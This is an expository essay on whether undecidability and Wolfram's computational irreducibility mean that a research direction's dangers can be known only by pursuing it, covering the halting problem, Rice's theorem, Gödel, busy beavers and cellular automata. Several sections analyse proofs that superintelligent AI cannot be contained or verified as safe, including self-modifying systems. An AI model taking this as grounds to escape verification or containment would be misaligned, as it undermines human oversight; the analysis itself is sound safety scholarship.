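# Undecidability, computational irreducibility and whether a research direction's dangers can be known before it is pursued

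## The claim that some dangers can be known only by doing the research

Funding bodies, ethics committees and governments often have to judge whether research is dangerous before anyone has done it. They mostly rely on experience with similar work. Two ideas from the theory of computation, the field that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out, appear to set a limit on such judgements that no amount of experience would remove. One comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that certain questions have no general method of solution. The other comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, who holds that nobody can predict some processes, even ones with very simple rules, except by running them. If research is a process of that sort, the dangers of some research could be known only by doing it.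 How far this inference holds depends mostly on whether research is such a process.

### A funder's problem

Suppose a laboratory applies for three years of funding to make 20,000 mixtures of common metals and measure whether each one conducts, magnetises, bends or burns. The application describes a *research direction*, a line of inquiry specified by its question and methods before its results exist. The *yield* is whatever the research produces if it is funded, which may be findings, techniques, artefacts or nothing. A *hazard* is any part of the yield that could cause serious harm, by accident or misuse. For example, one of the mixtures might catch fire in damp air when ground to a fine dust.

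A fact can also be a hazard. Suppose another mixture, painted onto a suitcase, hides the contents from airport scanners. The recipe might do harm even if the pot of paint never leaves its shelf. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He would call the exact recipe a data hazard. The bare idea that a thin metal film can hide objects from a scanner would be an idea hazard, since a competent person could work out the rest. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis notes that the term covers risks, so a paper can be an information hazard even if it later proves harmless. The post recommends the term "potential information hazard" where nobody has any specific reason for concern. The funder of the metals search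 faces at most a potential information hazard when the application arrives.

Information hazards also make it awkward to check for dangers in advance. A reviewer who works out beforehand that the dust will burn has only gained a warning, but one who works out the scanner paint has already made the dangerous discovery and now has to keep quiet about it. Bostrom observes that even thinking about a risk can do harm, because people with a good idea are tempted to share it.

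In a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back, and in the simplest version nobody sees a ball's colour until it is out, so a funder can decide only whether to keep drawing. Bostrom wants to recommend slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he concedes that this advice makes no real sense if every colour is a complete surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, and ties some together so that drawing one pulls out others. His advice to funding bodies relies on texture. They should ask, for instance, whether a project's intended findings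 would lower the skill a bioterrorist needs. The claim that some dangers can be known only by doing the research would mean that some black balls feel ordinary, however carefully people feel them before drawing.

Collingridge's dilemma, well known in technology policy, is a milder version of the problem. In a 1980 passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), David Collingridge wrote that while a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its social harms to justify controlling it, and that once the harms are plain, control has become slow and costly. One reason for the cost, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology have by then formed around it. But Collingridge was describing how little people usually know, and he thought they could do something about it.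 As Genus and Stirling read him, the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions, even when nobody has working knowledge of the new technology. The arguments from computation are more ambitious, because they concern what nobody could know, however many similar cases they had studied.

### Programs, machines and simulation

A *program* is a finite list of rules, an *input* is whatever the program starts from, and a *step* is one application of a rule. Turing made this exact with an imaginary device now called a *Turing machine*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as having an endless tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. One of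 the entry's examples has two states. In state A the machine writes 0, moves right and changes to state B; in state B it writes 1, moves right and changes back to A. On a blank tape it prints 010101 and so on forever.

Nobody has to run this trivial machine to know what it will do. It will never stop, and its millionth square will hold a 1 because every even-numbered square does.

Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, that if a step-by-step procedure can solve a problem, some Turing machine can too. Turing machines have unlimited memory and time, so a proof that none of them can do something applies to every computer anyone could build. But a proof that one can do it may be of no practical use, because the work might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

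Turing also described a *universal machine*, which takes as input the written program of any other machine, together with that machine's own input, and works through the other machine's steps, writing out each stage. This is *simulation*, and it is exact when one program simulates another. A chemist's simulation of a metal follows a theory of the metal, so its result can be wrong wherever the theory is.

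### The argument from undecidability

A question is *decidable* if one procedure gives the right yes or no on every case in finite time. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that the question whether a program will harm people is not decidable: no procedure answers it correctly for every program and every input. They had in mind an imagined AI far cleverer than any human being. Writers on AI still reason along these lines, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) builds on Rice's theorem, a general result of the same kind. Carried over to research, the argument looks like this:

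- U1. No procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program will do harm.
- U2. For every program and input there is a research direction whose yield contains a hazard exactly when that program, run on that input, does harm.
- U3. So no procedure can tell, for every research direction, whether its yield contains a hazard.
- U4. If no procedure can tell for every research direction, then there are some research directions for which nobody can tell except by pursuing them.
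- U5. So people can learn the dangers of some research directions only by pursuing them.

U2 is easy to grant, although it sounds extravagant. A laboratory could propose to run the program, connected to whatever equipment the harm requires, and report what happened. Contrived proposals like this one are enough for U3, so U3 gives no reason to think that a search through metal mixtures is one of the hard cases.

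Step U4 fails because the lack of one method for all cases does not show that any particular case is impossible to decide. Turing's results cover the machine that prints 010101, yet its whole future is easy to work out. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses the same point about Rice's theorem, which rules out a machine that gives the right verdict on every function but does not rule out right verdicts on particular functions. A funder has one application to assess, or a few hundred, and can use a different method on each.

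Undecidability is also an odd basis for arguing that we must learn by doing. Running a program for long enough will reveal any harm it is going to do, but a harmless program may never stop, and then no amount of watching can show that it is safe. So where dangers can't be predicted because there is no general test, pursuing the research can reveal a danger but may never show that there is none.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which deals with rules for the output of language models, points out that a policy against a given action within a given number of steps is decidable, because one can run the program for that many steps and check whether the action occurs. Research funding is also limited in roughly this way, for example to a three-year grant. Undecidability then no longer applies, and the funder's remaining question is whether the dangers can be found without doing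 the three years of research.

### The argument from irreducibility

For some processes Wolfram's answer is no. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* when there is no shortcut to its later states, so that, as Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), predicting it takes almost as many steps as the process itself. The obstacle is not ignorance of the rules. Wolfram suspects that the rules behind complex behaviour are often extremely simple, and that the effort goes into deducing their consequences. In *Computation All the Way Down* he describes running such a system and watching it as "just doing the experiment so to speak", a phrase that already takes a step from programs towards research. *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) goes further and applies irreducibility to science as a whole, which Wolfram expects to go on meeting "surprises" that nobody could see coming. The surprises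 he discusses there are scientific ones. To turn them into dangers takes some extra premises:

- I1. Some processes are computationally irreducible.
- I2. Some research directions are processes of this kind, with the yield as a later state.
- I3. In some of these, whether the yield contains a hazard depends on details that only the full run supplies.
- I4. Doing that much work, in whatever form, amounts to pursuing the research direction.
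- I5. So people can learn the dangers of some research directions only by pursuing them.

Unlike U1 to U5, this argument is valid, with no obvious error in its steps, but its premises may not be true of real research.

Irreducibility concerns chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. The 20,000 mixtures in I2 are a list, which the laboratory could measure in any order, or starting with the fifty that look most worrying. This is closer to Wolfram's 1981 search, in which he ran every rule in a small family of cellular automata (rows of cells that all change at each step by one fixed rule about their neighbours). He assumed that simple rules would behave simply, but he found one, rule 30, whose behaviour he had never imagined. His surprise is good evidence of what he expected, but much weaker evidence that there was no quicker way to make the discovery.

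The argument probably depends most on I3. Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, aspects that someone can work out with limited effort. If a danger falls into one of those pockets, a funder can foresee it while knowing almost nothing else about the yield. For example, a funder can suspect that fine metal dust may burn without knowing the exact melting point of mixture 9,014. The scanner paint is a harder case, because its danger might depend on the sort of detail that no rough description preserves.

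I4 holds for some hazards and not for others. A laboratory that can compute how the dust behaves may learn of the danger without making the dust, since a simulated fire does no damage. Simulating the scanner paint offers no protection, because the danger is the recipe and a successful simulation would supply it. On this point the argument is stronger for information hazards than for physical ones.

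### Three senses of "cannot be known in advance"

Much of the claim's appeal comes from conflating its different meanings. It may mean that there is *no general method*, no single procedure that gives the right answer in every case. Undecidability establishes only this, which is a fact about a whole class of cases. Or the claim may mean that there is *no quicker method*, so that running the process gives the answer but nothing that takes substantially less work does. Computational irreducibility concerns this second meaning.

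The phrase can also mean that *no concept yet exists* for stating the answer. Before 1896 no funder could have asked whether a mineral was radioactive, because nobody had the concept of radioactivity. The philosopher Karl Popper relied on this kind of ignorance when he argued that people cannot predict today what they will know only tomorrow. U1 to U5 and I1 to I5 don't cover this kind of ignorance, because they all start from a clear question that lacks only an answer. Alfonseca and colleagues even assume a programming language with an explicit operation for harming humans.

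A single case can have one of these problems without the others. The machine that prints 010101 belongs to a class with no general method, but its output is easy to predict. Programs with a fixed limit on their steps do have a general method, though it may be far too slow to use. A danger that nobody has a word for might be easy to detect once somebody has the word. A funder also may not need a certain answer. It would be very useful to know that one materials search in a thousand has ended badly, and neither argument, as it stands, rules out such knowledge.

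Several kinds of evidence bear on this claim. A proof settles a question for every case it covers but doesn't show how often hard cases occur. Counting across many computer programs gives a frequency, but only for the population chosen, and grant applications are not drawn from that population. Checking forecasts against outcomes measures how well people foresee actual results, but only on questions someone thought to ask, so it leaves out hazards that nobody could yet describe. Historical cases can establish whether people saw a particular danger coming, but they can't supply a rate because the record is biased. Bostrom remarks that the truly successful attempts to suppress a scientific finding might never appear in it.

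## Proofs that no general test for dangerous programs exists

The proof that no procedure can pick out all the harmful programs is short and builds on Turing's result about the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Both proofs are worth following line by line because the argument from undecidability to learning by doing relies on claims they do not prove.

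### The halting problem

Suppose a company sells a program called HALTS. A customer gives it the text of any program together with any input. After a finite time HALTS outputs "yes" if the program would stop on that input, and "no" if it would run forever. To see that no product can live up to this description, write a second program, CONTRARY, which contains HALTS as a part. CONTRARY takes the text of some program P and does the following:

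1. It runs HALTS on P, with P's own text as the input.
2. If HALTS outputs "yes", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop.
3. If HALTS outputs "no", CONTRARY stops.

A program can take its own text as input, because a text is only a string of symbols. A program that counts letters, for example, can count the letters in its own text.

Suppose CONTRARY runs on its own text. If HALTS outputs "yes", meaning that CONTRARY stops on its own text, then CONTRARY loops forever and "yes" was wrong. If HALTS outputs "no", CONTRARY stops at once and "no" was wrong. The company promised one of these two outputs and both are wrong, so HALTS does not work as promised. By the Church-Turing thesis, no other step-by-step procedure does either.

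The proof also shows how to construct, for any given product, a particular program and input on which that product fails. Suppose the product never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering. Then CONTRARY never finishes its first step, so it never stops. Anyone who trusts the product never to be wrong can work this out, and so knows the correct answer in the case where the product gives none.

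### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to what it computes. A program computes a function that pairs each input with an output, or with nothing if the program never finishes on that input. Under *Rice's theorem*, if the functions computed by some programs have a property and those computed by others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

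Take the property of giving 49 when the input is 7, and suppose somebody has a test for it that works on every program. Suppose also that a customer wants to know whether program P stops on input x. The customer writes a new program, WRAPPER, which does two things:

1. It sets its own input aside, simulates P on x, and throws away any result.
2. It then squares its own input and outputs the answer.

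If P stops on x, WRAPPER reaches the second step and turns 7 into 49. If P never stops on x, WRAPPER never gets past the first step and outputs nothing. The customer could therefore find out whether P stops by writing WRAPPER and applying the test for 49 to it, without ever running it. Since this works for every P and every x, the test would solve the halting problem, so there is no such test.

Squaring was an arbitrary choice. For another property, the second step can be any program that has it, unless a program with no output also has it, as with "never outputs 49". In that case the second step should be a program that lacks the property, and the customer reads the test's answers the other way round.

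The theorem covers only properties of the function a machine computes. Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, of Jaume I University in Spain, points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that anyone can decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them. He thinks this helps little with safety, which depends on what a system does and not on how its source code looks.

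### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction, but their second step harms people. They suppose that a function called Harm takes a program and its input and correctly returns whether running the program on that input will harm people. They also build into the programming language an operation called HarmHumans, which harms people and takes a finite time. Their program HaltHarm takes any Turing machine and any input for it, runs the machine on the input, and then executes HarmHumans. Running the machine harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when the machine stops, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. The 2016 preprint and the version published in 2021 contain the same proof.

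They conclude from this that nobody can compute how to contain the superintelligent AI they have in mind. But they define containment strictly, requiring a control program to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a control program that blocks everything, which would harm nobody, or one that blocks all the harmful programs and only some of the harmless ones.

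*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* also says that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the program in isolation, since the test itself must not hurt anyone. The proof does not use this claim, and as a general claim about prediction it is wrong, as the machine that prints 010101 shows. The published version also concedes that, in the best case, people would have to accept an error rate that is above zero but arbitrarily small. This concession fits poorly with the title, and an error rate that small would satisfy most funding bodies.

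Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard the problem is in practice. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that, among all those with a given number of states, leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape before it stops. In 2016 the record for five states was 4,098 symbols, after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines looked as if they would never stop, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge published a computer-checked proof that they never stop and that the old record is the maximum. Those particular machines were settled even though the general problem remains undecidable.

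### A program that does harm if Goldbach was wrong

There are short programs that no one has yet been able to classify as safe or dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproven, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, trying every smaller prime to see whether subtracting it leaves a prime. If the program finds a pair, it moves on to the next even number. If there is none, it does something terrible and stops. The search takes about ten lines of simple code, and the program is dangerous exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

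Mathematicians still do not know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function* (November 2026) lists it as unresolved. According to *Computational results on sums of a prime with squares or cubes* (2026), computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18, so anyone who ran the program would see nothing happen for a very long time. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh announced a proof in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (November 2026). They note that many unverified "proofs" are already in circulation, and the conjecture should count as open until other mathematicians have checked theirs.

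In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture. The new theorem is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers which each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The proof has passed a check in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. An earlier proof, by Alexander Mangerel in 2024, covered only sufficiently large even numbers and assumed another unproved hypothesis. The new theorem doesn't show that the Goldbach program is safe, because a number with an odd number of prime factors need not be prime. For example, 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, which has three prime factors.

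The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed, is equivalent to an inequality that a computer can check for one whole number after another. Somebody could have written a similar program that checks the numbers in turn and does harm at the first exception, and until recently nobody would have known whether it was dangerous. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis. The program would therefore be harmless however long it ran. Running it could not have shown this, because there would always have been infinitely many numbers left to check.

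### Danger can be confirmed, safety cannot

A property is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every case that has it and never outputs "yes" for a case that lacks it, though it may run forever on those cases. Doing harm is confirmable because one can run the program, preferably in a simulation that prints a warning instead of causing the harm, and wait.

A tester can still confirm that a program does harm on some input when there are infinitely many inputs to check. The tester runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If the program does harm on any input, this procedure eventually finds it.

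A finite run can show that a program is harmful, but it cannot in general show that a program is safe, and no other procedure can do so for every safe program. Suppose some procedure eventually output "yes" for every harmless program and never for a harmful one. A tester could run it alongside a simulation of the program under test. Eventually either the simulation would show the harm or the procedure would output "yes", so the tester could decide whether any given program was harmful, which would contradict the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues.

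By the same reasoning, no general method can calculate from a program's text how many steps the program must run before good behaviour so far guarantees good behaviour forever. If such a method existed, a tester could decide every case by running the program for that many steps.

Running the Goldbach program could therefore show that it is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Someone who says "we can only find out by trying" is probably hoping that a trial could show either.

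Undecidability also doesn't support learning by doing for a more general reason, which is that research is a physical process. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, defends the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can. In Fox's most extravagant example, someone encodes a string of symbols in entangled particles, throws them into a black hole, and later decodes the radiation that comes out. Fox thinks that even then a Turing machine could in principle compute the final string from the first one.

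Suppose a laboratory could settle every case, safe or dangerous, by carrying out the research. The laboratory would then be a physical system that computes the answer to the general question. If the thesis is true, a Turing machine could compute it too, and the theorem rules that out. So the theorem limits laboratories in the same way that it limits reviewers, and it can't be the reason a laboratory would find out something that a reviewer could not.

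### Every test fails somewhere

Step U4 infers from "no procedure can tell for every case" that "there are cases where nobody can tell". This inference is invalid because it reverses the order of "for every test" and "there is a program". The proofs establish that for every test there is a program on which that test fails, but the inference requires a program on which every test fails. No such program exists, because for any program and input, either a test that always outputs "harmful" or a test that always outputs "harmless" gives the right answer. A single case is therefore never undecidable. People may still lack a good reason to believe the right answer in a single case, but the theorem does not address reasons for belief.

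An online exchange about a mouse illustrates this common mistake. A writer had claimed that, by Rice's theorem, the only way to be certain what most algorithms will do is to run them step by step. A reader with a doctorate in programming languages replied with the case of Crumbs, a real mouse that had walked into a humane trap. Rice's theorem does rule out a checker that can determine, for every conceivable creature, whether it will ever walk into the trap. But the proof relies on a creature designed to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Crumbs had never seen the checker's code and couldn't have run it. People also wanted to know only what Crumbs would do that day, not what the mouse would eventually do given unlimited time.

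The writer removed the reference to Rice's theorem, and the reader in turn agreed with a more modest claim, that no shortcut avoids the work altogether for complicated algorithms such as those in brains. That may well be true, but it is a claim about effort and needs its own evidence.

Every test fails on infinitely many programs, because if it failed on only finitely many, someone could add a list of the right answers for those and have a perfect test. This can happen even with a single machine. A universal machine can simulate all the others, so no procedure can decide, for every input, whether it stops. A reviewer therefore does not avoid the problem by considering only one piece of equipment, if people can give that equipment endlessly many different instructions. But the failures may still be a tiny share of the cases anyone meets, and these proofs do not show how large that share is.

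### The strongest claim about a single program

Someone who wants a result about individual cases could reply that a correct guess is not enough. A funder wants to know that the research is safe, and knowing that a program is safe usually means having a proof. One theorem about proofs applies to specific programs.

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof and list all the proofs. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The theorem is that for every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to describe how a program runs, some program never halts, but the system has no proof that it never halts.

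Suppose that a consistent system F contained, for every program that never halts, a proof that it never halts. Then anyone could determine whether a given program halts by running it while listing the proofs in F. Either the program would halt, or a proof that it never halts would eventually appear in the list. Such a proof could not be false, because if the program did halt, the record of its run would give a proof in F that it halts, and F would be inconsistent. The method would therefore always give the right answer, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

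The logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 work gives an actual program of this kind, here called SEEK. It lists the theorems of F, and if it ever finds a contradiction, it does harm and stops. If F is consistent, SEEK is harmless, but F cannot prove this. Such a proof would amount to F proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this sort can do. Gumbau Mezquita applies this result to AI systems. He argues that some will be safe even though a given framework cannot prove it, so a verifier confined to that framework must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates.

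This is the closest undecidability comes to a danger that nobody can rule out, but it falls short. As before, each system has a program that it cannot prove harmless, but another system may be able to. F plus the axiom that F is consistent proves in a few lines that SEEK is harmless. (This new system has its own SEEK, which needs a further axiom.) Anyone who relies on F to certify other programs presumably already believes that F is consistent, so it would be strange for them to worry about SEEK.

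If F can prove neither that a program will do harm nor that it won't, the program is harmless. This is because if a program does harm at some step, the record of its run up to that step is a proof that it does, and F contains that proof. Likewise, if somebody showed that F can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, it would follow that the conjecture is true and that the program which tests it is harmless. People might needlessly refuse to run such programs. Running SEEK for a thousand years would not reassure anyone who doubted it, since the contradiction might always be in the next theorem.

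### Programs built to be checked

All these results concern arbitrary programs written by somebody else. A person who writes a program can choose one whose safety is easy to prove. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, works largely in this way, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in scheduling trains. They think it can't help with superintelligence, which would be written in a language able to express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The input is a serious practical difficulty, but the language is not, because people can also use it to write programs that are easy to prove safe.

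Besides the HaltHarm proof, Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem directly, treating "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as properties it covers. Fox disputes this second argument, saying that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral. Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute, and a trait may depend on more than the function. For instance, a program that outputs the word "open" is harmless when connected to a screen but may drown people when connected to a dam.

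The objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof, which follows directly from the halting problem and uses a program with the harm written into it. It does rule out taking any alarming word, calling it a non-trivial property and declaring it undecidable. Fox concludes cautiously that deciding whether a system has such a trait is not necessarily impossible, and that it may be possible to prove that certain systems meet certain wishes, such as being able to switch the system off.

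According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that advanced AI be restricted to finite architectures that are guaranteed to halt, so that somebody could in principle check all of their behaviour. The mathematics is sound. Suppose a machine has m bits of memory, including whatever keeps track of its place in the program, and receives nothing from outside while it runs. It can be in at most 2^m states. If it is still running after 2^m steps, it must have been in one of them twice, and it will repeat itself forever. Whether it ever does harm is therefore decidable.

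Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system, but he denies that this is enough for an AI that rewrites itself, because the guarantee would have to hold for whatever configuration comes next. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A logical sentence can describe a grid of moments and tape squares on which a given Turing machine starts correctly, follows its rules and stops. A finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine stops. A procedure that could confirm every sentence that holds on all finite grids could therefore confirm, for any machine that never stops, that it never stops. No such procedure exists, so a question about finite systems can still be undecidable if their size has no upper limit.

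He adds a version of Rice's theorem for systems that change over time, in which no algorithm can tell, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Having a second AI do the check raises the same question about that AI. He concludes that people can automatically certify lasting safety only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing, and that such systems are no longer general.

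The theorems are correct, but the conclusion is too strong for builders who can limit their systems. If a builder fixes the maximum memory in advance for all later versions together, the number of possible configurations is finite, however often the system rewrites itself. A builder can also reject any modification that lacks a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such measures and objects that each sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. That seems right, though a builder may find the sacrifice worthwhile. A research funder has less control, because a laboratory can choose its methods but not how the metals it studies behave.

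The bigger problem with the finite approach is time. A machine with only 100 bits of memory can be in about 10^30 different states. Going through them all at a billion steps a second would take some 40 trillion years, and an ordinary phone has billions of times more memory than this machine. Although the question is decidable, the obvious way of deciding it is too slow to use. Doing better would require a faster way to learn what the machine will do than following it step by step.

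## Wolfram's claim that some processes can only be run

Some machines' behaviour can be worked out much faster than by running them step by step. The clearest examples are *elementary cellular automata*, the family of simple rules that Wolfram searched in 1981. Each has an endless row of black and white cells, and a rule that sets every cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by listing the eight next colours in a fixed order, with 1 for black and 0 for white, and reading the list as a binary number.

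### Rules 90, 30 and 110

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Suppose row 0 has a single black cell and somebody wants to know what row 1,024 looks like. The pattern can spread by one cell on each side at every step, so row n has up to 2n + 1 cells to compute. Simulating every row up to row 1,024 takes 1,050,624 cell updates.

Algebra gives the row almost at once. Count black as 1 and white as 0, and let 1 + 1 = 0. A cell's new value is then the sum of its two neighbours' values. After two steps, its value is the sum of the original values of the cell two places to the left, the cell two places to the right, and the cell itself counted twice. The two copies of the cell itself cancel, so two steps of rule 90 are the same as one step that adds the values two places away on either side. By the same reasoning, four steps are the same as one step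 that adds the values four places away, and ten doublings give 1,024 steps. So row 1,024 has exactly two black cells, 1,024 places to either side of the start. Other rows are only slightly harder. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six of these long steps lead to row 1,000, which has 2^6 = 64 black cells.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Under this rule, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. A single black cell grows into a triangle with regular stripes on the left and what looks like noise in the middle and on the right. Rule 30 is close to rule 150, which people can predict. If p, q and r are the values of the left, middle and right cells, rule 150 is p + q + r modulo 2 and rule 30 is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Wolfram (2019) points out in *Announcing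 the Rule 30 Prizes* that all the complexity comes from the extra product, qr. Under rule 150, a cell in the column next to the centre is black if its row number, counting the top row as 1, ends in an odd number of zeros in binary. For row one billion, this means looking at 30 digits.

Under rule 110, a white cell takes its right neighbour's colour, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Small structures travel along the rows and collide. Matthew Cook used these structures to prove that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) describes the starting row as holding both the program and its input. If the program stops, the automaton settles into a repeating pattern.

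### From a conjecture to a principle

Wolfram developed his claim in papers of 1984 and 1985. He sorted cellular automata into four classes: those that reach a steady state, those that produce repeating or nested patterns, those that look random, and those that mix random-looking and regular structures. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that he relied on numerical experiments when he proposed that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. He also conjectured that most physical systems have no shortcut.

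Wolfram's reason for thinking that some processes can only be run is the *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, which he sets out in *A New Kind of Science*. It holds that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs a computation as sophisticated as any other. Predicting a process is also a computation. Wolfram argues that if the predictor's computation can't be more sophisticated than the process itself, the predictor can't systematically get ahead of the process. In a note to the book, *Intrinsic limits in science*, he compares this limit to Gödel's theorem. He is less impressed by the limits others have found in chaos theory and quantum measurement, which he suspects come from incomplete analysis.

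Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence does not really establish irreducibility. Two systems can compute the same things at very different speeds, and a process may take unnecessary steps that a predictor can skip. A complex-looking pattern does not guarantee irreducibility either, as Wolfram's own example of the powers of 3 in base 6 shows. Each digit depends only on the digit in the same place in the previous power and that digit's right-hand neighbour, so the powers form a six-colour cellular automaton. Its pattern looks complex, but 3^1,024 can be computed in only ten multiplications by starting with 3 and squaring repeatedly.

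In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of rule 30: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes work at least proportional to n. In the first billion steps the column doesn't repeat, and it has 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. Wolfram has tried neural networks and many statistical tests on it without finding any regularity. He shows that such evidence doesn't settle the matter with a four-colour automaton he found by searching, whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million. In October 2026 Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page about the prizes, still described the first question as unproved.

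Only the third question is directly about irreducibility, and the lower bound it proposes is weak. Simulating rule 30 as far as the nth cell takes about n² cell updates. Even if Wolfram is right that nobody can do it in fewer than about n steps, a method that takes about n might exist. For the billionth cell, that would be a billion steps instead of a billion billion. He says he doesn't doubt that known regularities in the pattern could reduce the work below n².

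### Defining irreducibility

Wolfram informally calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that this definition is hard to make precise. Taken literally, it is too strict, because a program could run rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout and swap them back at the end. That program isn't a shortcut, even though it never goes through rule 30's own earlier rows.

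They reject several simpler definitions. One requires the shortest program that prints row n to be longer than the shortest program that prints the number n. But an automaton that only adds a black cell to each end of a black block at every step meets this definition, even though anyone can write down its thousandth row. Another requires a row's *logical depth*, the time its shortest program takes to produce it, to grow like n². But each row may have its own shortest program, whereas a predictor is one program that must work for every row. Neither definition works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the centre cell is black, because a program that prints "yes" is always short and quick.

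A more natural definition, based on speed alone, counts an automaton as irreducible if no program that works for every n can find row n in substantially fewer than n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye think this captures only half of the idea, since a program might take just as long but compute the row in a different way. The digits of π illustrate the difference. Until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, but Wolfram notes that it still takes work at least proportional to n.

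Their final definition also covers how a program reaches row n. It uses what they call an approximation of a simulation, which is a program that, on its way to row n, writes down one intermediate result for each earlier row, in order. A single fixed converter must be able to turn each result quickly into the real row. For example, Rule 30 with its colours exchanged is an approximation of Rule 30, because the converter can change the colours back. An automaton is *computationally irreducible* if every program that computes row n for every n is an approximation of a simulation.

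The 2011 paper requires the converter to take much less time than a simulation spends on each row on average. For long rows, that is too little time even to write the row out, so Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, relaxed the limit to roughly the average time per row.

They prove from this definition that if an automaton is irreducible, no program that computes every row is substantially faster than the best simulation. Any such program is by definition an approximation, so one can insert the converter after each intermediate result and print the real rows. This turns the program into a full simulation and multiplies its running time by at most a constant. If the original program were substantially faster than the best simulation, the modified one would be too, which is impossible.

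A speed-up by a constant factor doesn't count as "substantial" here, even if the factor is large. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a way to run any elementary automaton in blocks. A table computed in advance lists what each of the roughly 17 million possible stretches of 24 cells does to its middle eight cells over eight steps. Each look-up then replaces 64 cell updates. This works even on Rule 30, which may well be irreducible. At the same ratio, a funder could forecast a three-year research project in 17 days, and irreducibility would then be little obstacle.

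The definition also covers only programs that work for every n. For a single n, the fastest program just prints the answer, although someone has to find that answer first. Zwirn's 2013 paper distinguishes strongly irreducible functions, which have no shortcut at any n, from irreducible ones, which only need to lack a shortcut at infinitely many n. An irreducible function could therefore be trivial to predict at every even n.

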